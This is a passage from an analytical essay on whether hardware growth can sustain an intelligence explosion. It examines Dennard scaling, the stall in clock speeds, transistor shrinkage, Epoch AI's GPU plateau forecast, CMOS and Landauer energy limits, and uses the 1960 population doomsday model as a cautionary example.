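Kurzweil accepts that physics sets a final limit, but he puts it trillions of times above the hardware of his day. At one doubling every two years, growth by a factor of a trillion would take 80 years, while Modis's factor of ten would take less than seven. They agree on premise 2 but disagree on premise 3. Elsewhere in his chapter, Modis gives a much higher limit. He expects computing power to fall at least 25 orders of magnitude short of the 10^50 FLOP/s that Kurzweil gives as the ultimate level, mostly because nobody will want so much. That would still permit up to 10^25 FLOP/s, a hundred million times the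 figure Yudkowsky used for the human brain.

According to the computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis, companies that jump to a newer technology as the old one nears its inflection point, which is halfway up a logistic curve, can start again on the steep part of another S-curve. They argue that exponential growth has to continue at three levels: the chip, the whole computer system and the community of users. Otherwise faster chips would sit idle in slow systems, or manufacturers would lack the customers to pay for the next generation.

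One of their examples shows how a jump can remove a ceiling. When clock speed stalled, manufacturers put several processors on each chip. Suppose a tenth of a program has to run in sequence and the rest can be divided among processors. Using 100 processors makes the program about nine times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than ten times faster. Programmers got around this limit by having each processor perform the same steps on a different part of a larger data set. With the same sequential portion, 100 processors can do about 90 times as much work in the same time. This helps only with tasks that have enough data to divide, but there turned out to be many of them.

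Denning and Lewis also explain why other industries have not done the same. A car that travelled 1,600 miles on a gallon of petrol would be about six doublings better than the most efficient cars, and there is no known way to build one. A chip consists of a vast number of nearly identical parts, so engineers could double their number by making each one smaller. This explains past growth but is weaker support for a forecast, because the advantage weakens once the parts can't shrink any further. Denning and Lewis accept that CMOS is near that point, and their optimism depends on at least one of its possible successors working.

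Past transitions between computing technologies do not guarantee another. Five technologies provide only four transitions, and if each had a 50% chance of success, all four would still succeed one time in sixteen. Kurzweil also chose a field in which successors had kept arriving, which biases the sample towards success. If each technology can improve a thousandfold and performance doubles every two years, a successor must be ready every twenty years, perform about as well as the old technology by then, and be able to improve another thousandfold.

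Modis adds that a series of small S-curves can form a larger one. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and each wave looked like a new beginning, but the number of elements was limited. Kurzweil calls this argument irrelevant to computing, where the overall trend had shown no slowdown. But early data don't show where a large S-curve will level off any better than they do for a small one. Settling whether the series will continue requires evidence about particular successor technologies and how much they could improve.

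In his comment on Modis's chapter, Vinge wrote that the critical question is what level of computation and software would be enough for superhuman intelligence, and whether progress will reach it. A series of technologies could reach that level even if the series eventually ends.

### The population forecast of 1960

World population is a test case of a faster-than-exponential trend that broke. The 1960 model that Thorstad recalls, by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois, appeared in *Science* and put the infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They reasoned that fruit flies in a bottle compete, so crowding slows their growth, whereas people can cooperate, so a larger population might grow faster. In their equation the growth rate rises with the population N:

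dN/dt = aN^(1+1/k)

They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population from the previous two thousand years and obtained k = 0.99. Growth was therefore almost proportional to N², the simplest form of singular growth. The solution is

N = 179 billion / T^0.99

where T is the number of years left before the infinity. The population doubles roughly every time half the remaining years have passed. The formula matched the estimates with a typical error of about 7 percent, and its authors calculated that someone in Napoleon's time could have predicted the date to within 30 years.

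The table compares the formula with population figures from Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.8 | about 1 |
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 2022 | 37 | 8 |
| 2026 | infinite | about 8.3 |

The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), dates population's departure from the curve to about 1993. Until then, the formula had predicted population better than most demographers had. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms puts population still ahead of the curve in 1994. The small disagreement is unsurprising, because the formula's figure and the actual population were almost equal then.

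The acceleration had ended some thirty years earlier. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that population growth peaked in the early 1960s, just after the paper appeared. Population took about 127 years to rise from one billion to two, another 47 to reach four and another 48 to reach eight. According to the formula, the last doubling should have taken only about 27 years. Because population had been above the curve, it did not fall below it until the 1990s, so anyone who compared only the totals would have noticed the break three decades late.

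Population growth slowed because birth rates fell, not because people ran out of food or space. The demographer Dean Spears explains in the same article that the growth had come mainly from falling death rates, especially among children, and not from larger families. Death rates can fall only so far, and once most children survive, parents tend to have fewer. Contraception, education and the move to cities reduced births further. Von Foerster and his colleagues had written that stopping population growth would require roughly halving the birth rate. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that the rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. The latest UN projection, cited in Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), has population peaking at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then declining, whereas a logistic curve would level off.

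Growth can level off far below any physical ceiling when the process driving it changes. The same could happen to hardware if the demand for faster chips or the money to develop them ran out. Population growth had also accelerated for centuries before it slowed, so the example supports the claim that such trends end, but not that they end before anything dramatic happens.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026) summarises the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse's view that the way someone builds a model limits in advance what it can predict. For example, the 1960 equation reaches infinity at some date for any positive k. A logistic curve levels off at a ceiling, as Modis found when he fitted it to 2,000 years of population data.

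In *1960* (Alexander, 2019), the blogger Scott Alexander attributes the break to the failure of a feedback loop. In his account, more people produced more technology, which supported more people, until population growth slowed and the supply of new researchers slowed with it. He suggests that AI could restart the loop by turning money into researchers, which is also how Solomonoff's research community grows.

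## Why processor speed stopped rising and how far transistors can shrink

Clock speed is the one exponential trend in hardware that has clearly stalled. *CPU DB*, by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, gives a top speed of 740 kHz, or 740,000 steps per second, for the first single-chip processor, Intel's 4004 of 1971. The table compares it with two later Intel processors described in Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* (2014).

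| Year | Processor | Clock speed | Transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 4004 | 0.00074 GHz | 2,300 |
| 2004 | Pentium 4 570J | 3.8 GHz | 125 million |
| 2014 | Core i7-4790K | 4.0 GHz | 1.4 billion |

Processor clock speed rose about 5,000-fold in the first 33 years but only 5 percent in the next ten, while the number of transistors kept growing. The fastest desktop chips of 2024 could reach about 6 GHz in short bursts, only 1.6 times the speed of 2004.

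When clock speeds stopped rising, processors lost a large source of their past gains. The computer scientist John Hennessy estimates that processors became about a million times faster over forty years, which is about twenty doublings. Clock speed rose from 3 MHz to 4 GHz, a factor of about 1,300 (Hennessy, 2019), which accounts for roughly half of those doublings.

### Why smaller transistors used to be faster

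In 1974, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, set out rules for shrinking a transistor so that it would switch faster without making the chip hotter. Engineers call this Dennard scaling. It follows from the formula for the power a transistor uses when it switches:

P = C × V² × f

C is the capacitance, or how much charge the transistor needs per volt, V is the supply voltage, and f is the number of switches per second. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 times its former size, which fits about twice as many transistors into the same area. Capacitance falls by the same factor. If they also lower the voltage by that factor, each transistor can switch 1.43 times as fast and uses 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43 = 0.49 times as much power. Twice as many transistors, each using about half the power, give off about the same heat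 per square millimetre as before.

| After one shrink to 0.7 | Voltage falls too | Voltage stays fixed | Voltage and clock stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | × 1.43 | × 1.43 | × 1 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.49 | × 1 | × 0.7 |
| Transistors per area | × 2.04 | × 2.04 | × 2.04 |
| Power per area | × 1 | × 2.04 | × 1.43 |

Five such shrinks would make a chip six times as fast and give it 35 times as many transistors without making it hotter. If the voltage stayed fixed, they would multiply the heat per square millimetre by 35. The heat would still rise if the clock speed were also fixed, because the extra transistors would use more power than the smaller capacitance of each one would save.

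In practice, designers pushed clock speeds up faster than the rules allowed. Borkar, an engineer at Intel, found that frequency had doubled with each generation instead of rising by 43 percent, partly because designers had divided the work into shorter steps, so a signal passed through fewer transistors per clock tick. The extra speed added heat. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues report in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that power per area rose 30-fold even while voltages fell roughly in line with transistor size. Chips were therefore already hot when voltages stopped falling.

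### Why voltages stopped falling

A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current. The amount depends on its threshold voltage, the voltage at which it turns on. Lowering the threshold makes the transistor faster at a given supply voltage but increases leakage exponentially. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, equate a threshold reduction of about 100 millivolts with a tenfold increase in leakage at high operating temperature.

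If a shrink lowers the threshold from 0.30 to 0.21 volts, each transistor leaks about eight times as much current. With twice as many transistors in the same area, leakage per square millimetre rises about sixteenfold. While thresholds were high, leakage stayed negligible even after an increase of this size, but by the early 2000s such an increase mattered.

Making the transistor smaller cannot fix this, because the exponential depends on the thermal voltage, kT/q, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and q is the charge of an electron. The thermal voltage is about 26 millivolts at room temperature, whatever the size of the transistor. Lowering the supply voltage alone would save power but slow the circuit, because fast switching requires a supply voltage well above the threshold voltage. Dennard and his co-authors concluded that high-performance chips had reached the best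 compromise at the 90 nm generation, with a supply of 1 to 1.2 volts. Lowering the supply and threshold voltages further would have increased total power for the same performance.

Leakage through the insulating layer under the transistor's gate, the terminal that switches it, was a separate problem. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) reports that this leakage became significant once the layer was less than seven atoms thick. Manufacturers responded in 2007 with materials such as hafnium oxide, which have the same electrical effect in a thicker layer. In an experimental version that Moore described in 2003, leakage fell a hundredfold. The new materials reduced electron tunnelling through the insulator but did not change the thermal voltage, so supply voltages stayed close to one volt.

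Intel foresaw the heat problem but underestimated its effect on clock speed. In The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001), Pat Gelsinger, then in charge of the company's chip architecture, warned that chips would be as hot as the surface of the sun by 2015 if designs did not change. Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, also predicted processors running at 20 to 30 GHz by 2010. Most of the later part of the exponential in Kurzweil's chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic* was also a forecast that proved wrong. The chart's source note shows that its values for 2001 to 2016 came from a 2002 industry roadmap.

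### How total throughput kept growing

Manufacturers used the extra transistors to do more work at each step. Two processors at half speed can do as much as one at full speed if the work can be divided, and they can run at a lower voltage. If halving the speed lets the voltage fall from 1.0 to 0.7 volts, each switch takes about half as much energy, and the pair does the same work using about half the power. This is why Horowitz and colleagues recommended parallel units as a way to improve performance with almost no extra energy.

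PC Gamer's *Life after Moore's Law* notes that a 2018 processor had the same 3.5 GHz base speed as one from 2012, but 16 cores (separate processing units) instead of four.

Performance on a single task improved much more slowly after about 2004. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reports that it had grown by more than 50 percent a year until then. Later gains came partly from wider designs and better memory. *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) fits a straight line to 9,161 benchmark results from 2017 to 2024, a trend in which performance rises by the same amount each year and the percentage growth rate therefore falls.

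Graphics processors take parallelism much further. They have thousands of simple cores that perform the same operation on different numbers, which suits both images and the large multiplications in neural networks. Adding cores requires more transistors. In Epoch AI's data on graphics processors, the number of cores doubled every 2.70 years and the number of transistors every 2.68. Brian, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore goes too far when he argues that most hardware gains in machine learning came from this kind of specialised design and had nothing to do with Moore's law.

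Using less precise numbers provided another large gain. The size of a circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length in bits, so shorter numbers leave room for many more multipliers. Nvidia rates its H100 chip, released in 2022, at about 67 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers in the ordinary cores and almost 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers in the units built for matrix multiplication. Neural networks tolerate the rounding errors surprisingly well, but this source of growth is limited, because going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings and two more would leave a single bit.

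### What parallel chips cannot speed up

The limit on dividing a program among processors, which an earlier example put at a tenfold gain, is known as Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work can run in parallel on N processors, the program runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Suppose a chip-design program takes 1,000 hours on one processor, and 50 of those hours consist of steps that each need the result of the one before. With 1,000 processors, the other 950 hours shrink to just under one hour, so the job takes about 51 hours and runs 19.6 times as fast. A second thousand processors would save only about half an hour more, while doubling the speed of every processor would save more than 25 hours. Adding processors can never make the program more than 20 times as fast, which is a little over four doublings.

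The stall in clock speeds matters for the speed explosion because the halving series requires each designer to think twice as fast after every round. When clock speeds were rising, this happened almost automatically, because the same program ran faster on the next machine. Adding cores mainly adds more designers. That is enough for Solomonoff's equations, but research in which each experiment depends on the last is harder to divide among them.

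A neural network must do some of its work in sequence, because it processes each word through a series of layers and each layer needs the output of the one before. Language models also normally produce text one word or part of a word at a time. If a network had 1,000 layers and passing data from each layer to the next took 10 microseconds, every word would take at least 10 milliseconds. The model could then write no more than 100 words a second, however many chips it used. Programmers can partly get around this limit by having a smaller model draft several words for the large one to check together.

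Machines could still think faster than humans despite the stall, because transistors switch billions of times a second, while neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times. Engineers can also make a given network answer faster by placing memory closer to the cores or by building circuits for that network alone, but they have to find such improvements one by one. The version of the singularity argument in which Moore's law itself keeps doubling the speed of thought lost its main support around 2004, when processor speeds stopped rising.

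### What a "3 nm" chip measures

Transistors have continued to shrink, though much less than the names of successive generations suggest. Manufacturers name each generation, or node, after a length, such as 5 nm or 3 nm. These names once roughly matched a real dimension but are now marketing labels. In the 2021 edition of the industry's International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, a 3 nm process has gates 48 nm apart and its closest wires 24 nm apart. For the next generation, labelled 2.1 nm, the distances are 45 and 20 nm. Multiplying the two distances gives a 22 percent reduction in the area each transistor takes up, compared with about 50 percent if the labels were real lengths.

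Different parts of the transistor also stopped shrinking at different times. The gate insulator reached its limit in the 2000s. The gate is still more than 10 nm long, because current leaks underneath it when it gets too short. Asterisk cites a 2015 estimate that heat alone would make silicon transistors switch at random once the gate was 4 to 5 nm long. Transistors made of other materials could have shorter gates, and a Chinese laboratory has reported one of 0.34 nm, but making one such transistor doesn't show that a hundred billion can be made.

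Manufacturers have limited leakage by changing the transistor's shape. In older designs the gate lay on top of a flat channel. From 2011 it wrapped around three sides of an upright fin, and in the newest designs it surrounds a stack of thin horizontal sheets. Surrounding more of the channel gives the gate better control over it, which allows the gate to be shorter. Most of the remaining gains in density come from packing these parts closer together and moving wires out of the way.

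Memory cells have shrunk less than logic circuits. The fast memory on a processor, called SRAM, usually stores each bit in six transistors. These must be well matched, but random differences between transistors grow as the transistors get smaller, as Dennard and colleagues warned in 2006. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, later published the same SRAM cell area, 0.021 square micrometres, for its main 3 nm process as for its 5 nm one, although logic circuits became about 60 percent denser. The overall density of a chip with a lot of memory therefore rose by much less than 60 percent.

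The main memory outside the processor, DRAM, stores each bit as a charge in a capacitor. The capacitor needs a minimum surface area to hold a readable charge, so manufacturers have made it taller as they made it narrower. DRAM's price and capacity largely stagnated from about 2010. According to Asterisk, peak DRAM bandwidth rose only 30-fold in twenty years, while processor FLOP/s rose 90,000-fold. A processor can't reach its peak speed when its cores are waiting for data.

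### Epoch AI's forecast of a plateau

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, published in 2022, estimates when these limits will stop the growth of graphics processors. It uses data on 1,948 models released between 2006 and 2021. Two variables, the number of cores and the process size, explain 95 percent of the variation in performance:

log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 log₁₀(process size in nm)

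Doubling the number of cores at the same process size gives 1.9 times the performance. Halving the process size alone gives only 1.3 times the performance, but smaller transistors also allow more cores to fit on a chip.

Epoch AI assumes in its model that transistors will stop shrinking at or before 0.7 nm, slightly more than the width of a silicon atom, and that the limit is probably below 3 nm. After that, designers can add cores only by using fewer transistors in each, down to roughly the lowest number seen so far. The median date is 2030 for the limit on transistor size and 2033 for the limit on transistors per core. Epoch AI projects that performance will then level off at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s for 32-bit numbers, starting between 2027 and 2035.

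Chips released since then fit the forecast but remain well below the top of its range. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, released in January 2025, peaks at 105 trillion FLOP/s, just inside the predicted range. The formula gives only about 59 trillion for its 21,760 cores and 5 nm-class process, partly because it leaves out clock speed. The card is not close to either of the assumed limits. Its process is two generations behind the newest, and it has about 4.2 million transistors per core, compared with a historical minimum of 0.6 million. Performance would have to double another 3.3 times to reach the top of the range. At the rate Epoch AI found for leading cards, one doubling every 2.69 years, that would happen in late 2033.

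The figure of 0.7 nm is the weakest part of the model. Epoch AI took the figure from the width of a fin in a laboratory prototype and applied it to process size, which Epoch AI calls "a made-up term". It justified this by showing that process size had closely tracked the smallest dimension of a transistor. But a process named 0.7 nm could still have gates tens of nanometres apart, and no physical law would stop a manufacturer from giving the next one a smaller name. Real dimensions could also stop shrinking before the names reach 0.7 nm.

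The ceiling also applies only to one kind of chip and one kind of arithmetic. The model excludes the matrix units that run most AI computation. The H100's matrix units had already reached about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers in 2022. The model also excludes stacked chips. An estimate cited by Epoch AI puts the remaining improvement in transistor density at 20- to 100-fold, or between four and seven more doublings. The higher figure depends on whether stacking works.

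### Current processes and stacking

The most advanced processes in production in 2026 are TSMC's N2, Samsung's 2 nm process and Intel's 18A (18 ångströms, or 1.8 nm). All three use the stacked-sheet transistor and entered production in 2025. Intel's process also moves the power supply wires to the back of the chip, which leaves more room for signals on the front. TSMC scheduled A16, its own process with power wires on the back, for the second half of 2026 and a further generation, A14, for 2028. Samsung has postponed its 1.4 nm process from 2027 to 2029.

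According to TSMC, N2 fits about 15 percent more transistors into a given area than the main 3 nm process, and A14 should add another 20 percent. Together, these gains would multiply density by about 1.4 in the five years from 2023 to 2028, compared with 5.7 if density doubled every two years. Each generation also uses 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed. But even if TSMC meets its targets, there is a clear slowdown in the growth of density, which is what Moore's law is usually taken to describe.

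Building upwards could make up for some of this. CMOS circuits use transistors in complementary pairs, which normally lie side by side. Intel, Samsung and TSMC have demonstrated pairs stacked one on top of the other, and the Belgian research institute imec expects them in products in the early 2030s. Asterisk estimates that stacking could double density. That would be a single doubling, and adding a third or fourth layer without damaging the first two would be harder.

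Manufacturers already stack finished chips. AMD sells processors with extra memory chips on top, and AI chips sit next to stacks of DRAM chips. In principle, manufacturers can keep adding layers without shrinking the transistors. A hundred layers of 900 square millimetres, each with a billion transistors per square millimetre, would hold 90 trillion transistors. Nvidia's B200, which joins two large chips side by side, has 208 billion.

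Heat makes such a stack much harder to use. If each layer used 100 watts, a block a few millimetres thick would give off 10 kilowatts, so coolant would have to flow between the layers. Memory suits stacking better because only a small part of it is active at a time, although DRAM loses its charge faster when hot. Stacking also barely lowers the cost of a transistor, because the factory still has to process every layer. It can considerably raise the maximum number of transistors per chip, but it doesn't make them smaller, faster and cheaper all at once, as shrinking them used to.

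### The record of predictions

People have long predicted the end of Moore's law, and Moore himself was wrong several times about how small chip features could get. In his 2003 talk at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference, he recalled thinking that lines would never get narrower than one micron, or 1,000 nm, because light cannot easily print details smaller than its wavelength. He later moved the limit to a quarter of a micron, or 250 nm. By the time of the talk, manufacturers were producing 90 nm chips. He had also calculated around 1968 that insulating layers thinner than 100 nm would be too uneven to work, but by 2003 they were about 2 nm thick.

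Forecasts of continued growth have a mixed record too:

| Forecast by Intel | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Made in 1989 for 2000 | 50 million transistors, over 250 MHz | 42 million, 1.5 GHz |
| Made in 2001 for 2010 | 1 billion transistors, 20–30 GHz | over 1 billion, under 4 GHz |

Intel predicted the number of transistors well in both forecasts. Its first forecast of clock speed was six times too low and its second was at least five times too high, because it didn't foresee that growth in clock speed would accelerate and then stall.

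Engineers got past the limits Moore expected because each depended on a method or material that could be replaced. They found shorter wavelengths and better ways of printing, and the chemistry of the insulator turned out to be more uniform than his statistics assumed. The limit on voltage has lasted more than twenty years because it comes from the thermal voltage, which no new material changes in an ordinary transistor. Engineers can work around some of today's limits on size by changing the shape or material of gates and stacking layers, but a silicon channel cannot be thinner than an atom. InternetNews' *Intel Co-Founder Wants to Delay 'Forever'* quotes Moore saying that the direction below 30 nm was unclear, and engineers found one. But the industry's own 2022 roadmap, which Epoch AI quotes, expects the shrinking of these dimensions to "slow down and saturate around 2028". TSMC's planned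 gains of 15 to 20 percent per generation make that forecast more credible than Moore's early ones, which he made while density was still doubling every few years.

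## Energy limits on computation

Stacking can add transistors to a chip after they stop shrinking, but every operation still uses energy, which ends up as heat. Physics sets a minimum energy for some operations, so energy efficiency is a direct test of the physical half of premise 3, the claim that the ceiling is near.

### Why erasing a bit costs energy

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it held 0 or 1, which reduces its possible states from two to one. Entropy is k times the natural logarithm of the number of equally likely states, so the bit's entropy falls from k ln 2 to zero. Total entropy can't fall under the second law of thermodynamics, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2 of entropy, which they do by absorbing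 at least kT ln 2 of heat.

At 300 kelvin, or 27°C, the minimum is

1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^-21 joules

Landauer's principle implies that one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits at room temperature. *Limits on fundamental limits to computation* (Markov, 2014) reports that an experiment confirmed the principle in 2012.

Ordinary logic gates erase information too. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. Landauer's limit therefore applies to ordinary processors, but they use far more energy than this minimum. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that switching one gate takes at least 10^-16 joules, which is 35,000 times the limit.

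### The limit for CMOS chips

Ho and his co-authors asked how far current types of chip could close that gap. They considered three ways a chip loses energy: switching transistors, charging wires and leakage. They assumed 4-bit numbers because shorter numbers take less energy, which gives a higher ceiling, and 4 bits is about the shortest length that works for training neural networks.

The estimate for the transistors multiplies the energy per switch by the number of switches per operation. A transistor that used only the Landauer minimum could not hold a bit reliably against random thermal motion, and reliability probably takes 10 to 100 times more energy. The estimate uses a range of 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules per switch, taken from earlier studies. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, and typically a tenth of them switch at each step, which makes 30 switches. Control circuits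 and other overhead could raise this to 3,000. Together, these ranges give between 3.3 × 10^14 and 1.1 × 10^18 operations per joule.

The wires lose energy because a chip sends a signal by charging a wire to the supply voltage and later discharging it. The loss per operation is the product of the capacitance per metre, the average length of a wire, the number of wires charged and the square of the voltage:

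| Factor | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^-11 farads | 2 × 10^-10 farads |
| Average wire length | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 volts | 0.6 volts |

These figures give between 2.4 × 10^13 and 1.3 × 10^19 operations per joule. The paper prints the upper figure as 1.3 × 10^18, apparently by mistake, since it later uses about 10^19.

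Leakage turned out to be negligible with fin-shaped transistors. The 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100 would waste only about 0.01 watts in total, whereas they would waste 520 watts, most of the chip's 700-watt rating, if each leaked as much as an older flat transistor. The case for neglecting leakage is weakest at the lowest voltages. Even an ideal transistor needs 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold, so at 0.1 volts it carries at most 46 times as much current when on as when off. Ho et al. cite a study in which leakage made it counterproductive to go below about 0.2 volts. Raising the minimum from 0.1 to 0.2 volts would quadruple the lowest possible loss in the wires.

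At the geometric midpoints of the ranges, an operation takes 300 switches, and each switch loses about 1.7 × 10^-19 joules in the transistor and 1.8 × 10^-19 in the wire. These two remaining losses total 1.1 × 10^-16 joules per operation, or 9 × 10^15 operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from all the ranges many times and got a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. Their figure is lower because when one of the two losses is much larger than the other, it dominates the total.

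To compare this limit with the H100, Ho and colleagues converted it from 4-bit to 16-bit numbers. A multiplier for numbers four times as long needs about sixteen times as many gates, which lowers the limit to 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule. The H100 managed 1.4 × 10^12, so there was room for a 207-fold improvement, or 7.7 doublings. They give a range of 50-fold to 1,000-fold for this improvement. The range covers about one standard deviation either way, so under their model there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the true figure lies outside it.

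### How much of the room chips have used

Nvidia rates the B200, from the generation after the H100, at about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 1,000 watts. That is 2.25 × 10^12 operations per joule, 1.6 times as many as the H100. Both chips' speeds exclude a mode that skips zeros and doubles the advertised speed. The estimated limit is about 130 times the B200's efficiency, so the improvement over the H100 amounts to less than one of the 7.7 doublings between the H100 and the limit.

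The B200 can also do 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. This makes it more than six times as efficient as the H100 at 16 bits, but mostly because it uses shorter numbers. At 4 bits, the B200's efficiency is about 520-fold short of the limit. The gap is wider than at 16 bits because the chip only doubles its speed each time the numbers halve in length, whereas under the model's assumptions an ideal chip would quadruple it.

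Ho and his co-authors cite a doubling time for computers' energy efficiency of 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and 2.7 years since then. At the slower rate, chips would reach the CMOS limit around 2043, or between 2037 and 2049 if the remaining improvement is 50- to 1,000-fold. The efficiency gain between Nvidia's H100 and B200, announced two years apart, implies a doubling time of about three years. Efficiency growth could slow well before these dates if each remaining gain is harder to get.

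New transistor designs still improve energy efficiency. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that IBM has made an experimental chip with vertically stacked transistors that is up to 70 percent more energy-efficient than its 2 nm chip of 2021. IBM hopes the new chip will reach the market within about five years. A 1.7-fold gain is three-quarters of a doubling, which is slow progress for a decade if nothing else improves.

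### Whether moving data sets a nearer limit

Some engineers think chips are much less than a factor of 200 from their limit, because most of the energy goes into moving bits rather than combining them. Shrinking a transistor reduces the energy it needs, but a millimetre of wire has about the same capacitance whether it is thick or thin. A thinner wire also has more resistance, which slows the signal. Ho and colleagues found that wire capacitance per unit length stayed the same in the industry's roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. In the chips Markov reviewed, wires and the amplifiers along them used 30 to 60 percent of the energy.

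The worst-case figures for wires make the near limit look plausible. They mostly follow the industry's roadmap, in which the distance between gates shrinks only from 48 to 38 nm by 2037. With these figures, charging one wire takes 1.4 × 10^-17 joules. The H100 uses only 3.5 times as much per switch, 4.8 × 10^-17 joules, if a tenth of its transistors switch at each clock tick. Designers could also use fewer switches per operation. The H100 has roughly 50,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per tick, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 5,000. Removing all this overhead would bring the total gain to about 35-fold, somewhat below the range that Ho and his co-authors give.

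But this calculation depends heavily on the assumption that a tenth of the H100's transistors switch at each tick. If half of them did, each switch would use about 10^-17 joules, which is below the supposed minimum. Locating a limit to within a factor of four this way requires knowing how many transistors actually switch.

Memory is a more serious problem for the 200-fold estimate, which counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit. A 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), according to figures collected by Ho and his co-authors. Reading one bit from the main memory outside the processor takes about 5 picojoules, so fetching a 16-bit number takes about 80, over 500 times as much as the operation. Chips reduce this energy use by using each number many times per fetch. If 1,000 operations share each fetch, memory adds only 0.08 picojoules per operation.

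At the CMOS limit, though, the arithmetic would take 0.0034 picojoules per operation, and memory would use over twenty times as much energy as everything else. Better transistors alone could therefore raise the whole system's efficiency to only about 1.2 × 10^13 operations per joule, five times the B200's rating.

This would limit only one design. Engineers can put memory closer to the processor, enlarge the on-chip memory so that each number is reused more, or carry data over long distances with light. Lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.2 volts would also cut the energy for charging a wire twelvefold. Markov estimated that circuits running slowly near their minimum voltage might use a hundred times less energy. Better transistors alone are therefore unlikely to give anything like a 200-fold gain, but no known law prevents one if designers also improve the wires and memory.

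### From CMOS to the Landauer limit

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, accepts the 200-fold estimate for CMOS and also estimates the larger gains that other technologies might allow. It starts from a limit of 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it loses at least eight bits of information, which the note rounds up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. This gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Present chips perform about 10^13, so the possible improvement is about three-million-fold, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

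Forethought's figure of ten erasures is too low for an ordinary circuit. It counts only the information lost between the inputs and the output, but the gates inside a multiplier also lose information. The minimum of 30 switches for a 4-bit operation corresponds to 120 for an 8-bit one. A circuit that lost only ten bits would have to be almost entirely reversible inside, yet Forethought presents the figure as a limit for irreversible computing.

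The estimate also assumes that each erasure dissipates exactly kT ln 2, with no extra energy for speed or reliability, and that wires dissipate none. The note doesn't specify the numerical precision for its figure for present chips. The table compares three ceilings with the B200's 8-bit rating of 4.5 × 10^12 operations per joule.

| Ceiling | 8-bit operations per joule | Room above the B200 |
|---|---|---|
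| CMOS estimate of Ho and colleagues | 1.2 × 10^15 | 260-fold |
| 120 switches at 3 × 10^-20 joules each, with free wires | 2.8 × 10^17 | 60,000-fold |
| Forethought's Landauer estimate | 3 × 10^19 | 7-million-fold |

The middle row uses the lowest energy per switch that Ho and his co-authors considered, so it is still optimistic. It takes two orders of magnitude off Forethought's estimate. The remaining gains beyond the CMOS estimate would require a successor to CMOS whose wires use far less energy, and nobody has built one yet.

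### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. A reversible gate keeps enough information in its outputs to recover its inputs. For example, a gate can take bits a and b and return a together with a new bit that is 1 if a and b differ. Feeding the two outputs through the same gate restores b.

Whole programs can be reversible too. The magazine Works in Progress describes a method that the physicist Charles Bennett published in 1973. The computer works forward to the answer, copies it, and then runs backward to its starting state, so it never has to erase its intermediate results. This requires about twice as many steps, plus enough memory to hold those results in the meantime.

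To save energy in practice, a chip also has to recover the charge on its gates and wires. An ordinary circuit charges them abruptly and then drains them to ground, losing CV² in total, where C is the capacitance and V the voltage. An adiabatic circuit raises and lowers its supply voltage gradually, so most of the charge flows back into the supply. If R is the resistance and each ramp lasts a time t much longer than RC, the loss per ramp is about

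CV² × RC/t

If charging and discharging each take 100 times RC, together they lose CV²/50 of energy. The circuit must also be logically reversible, because an adiabatic gate that erases a bit loses the full CV² rather than just kT ln 2, according to *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on software for designing such circuits.

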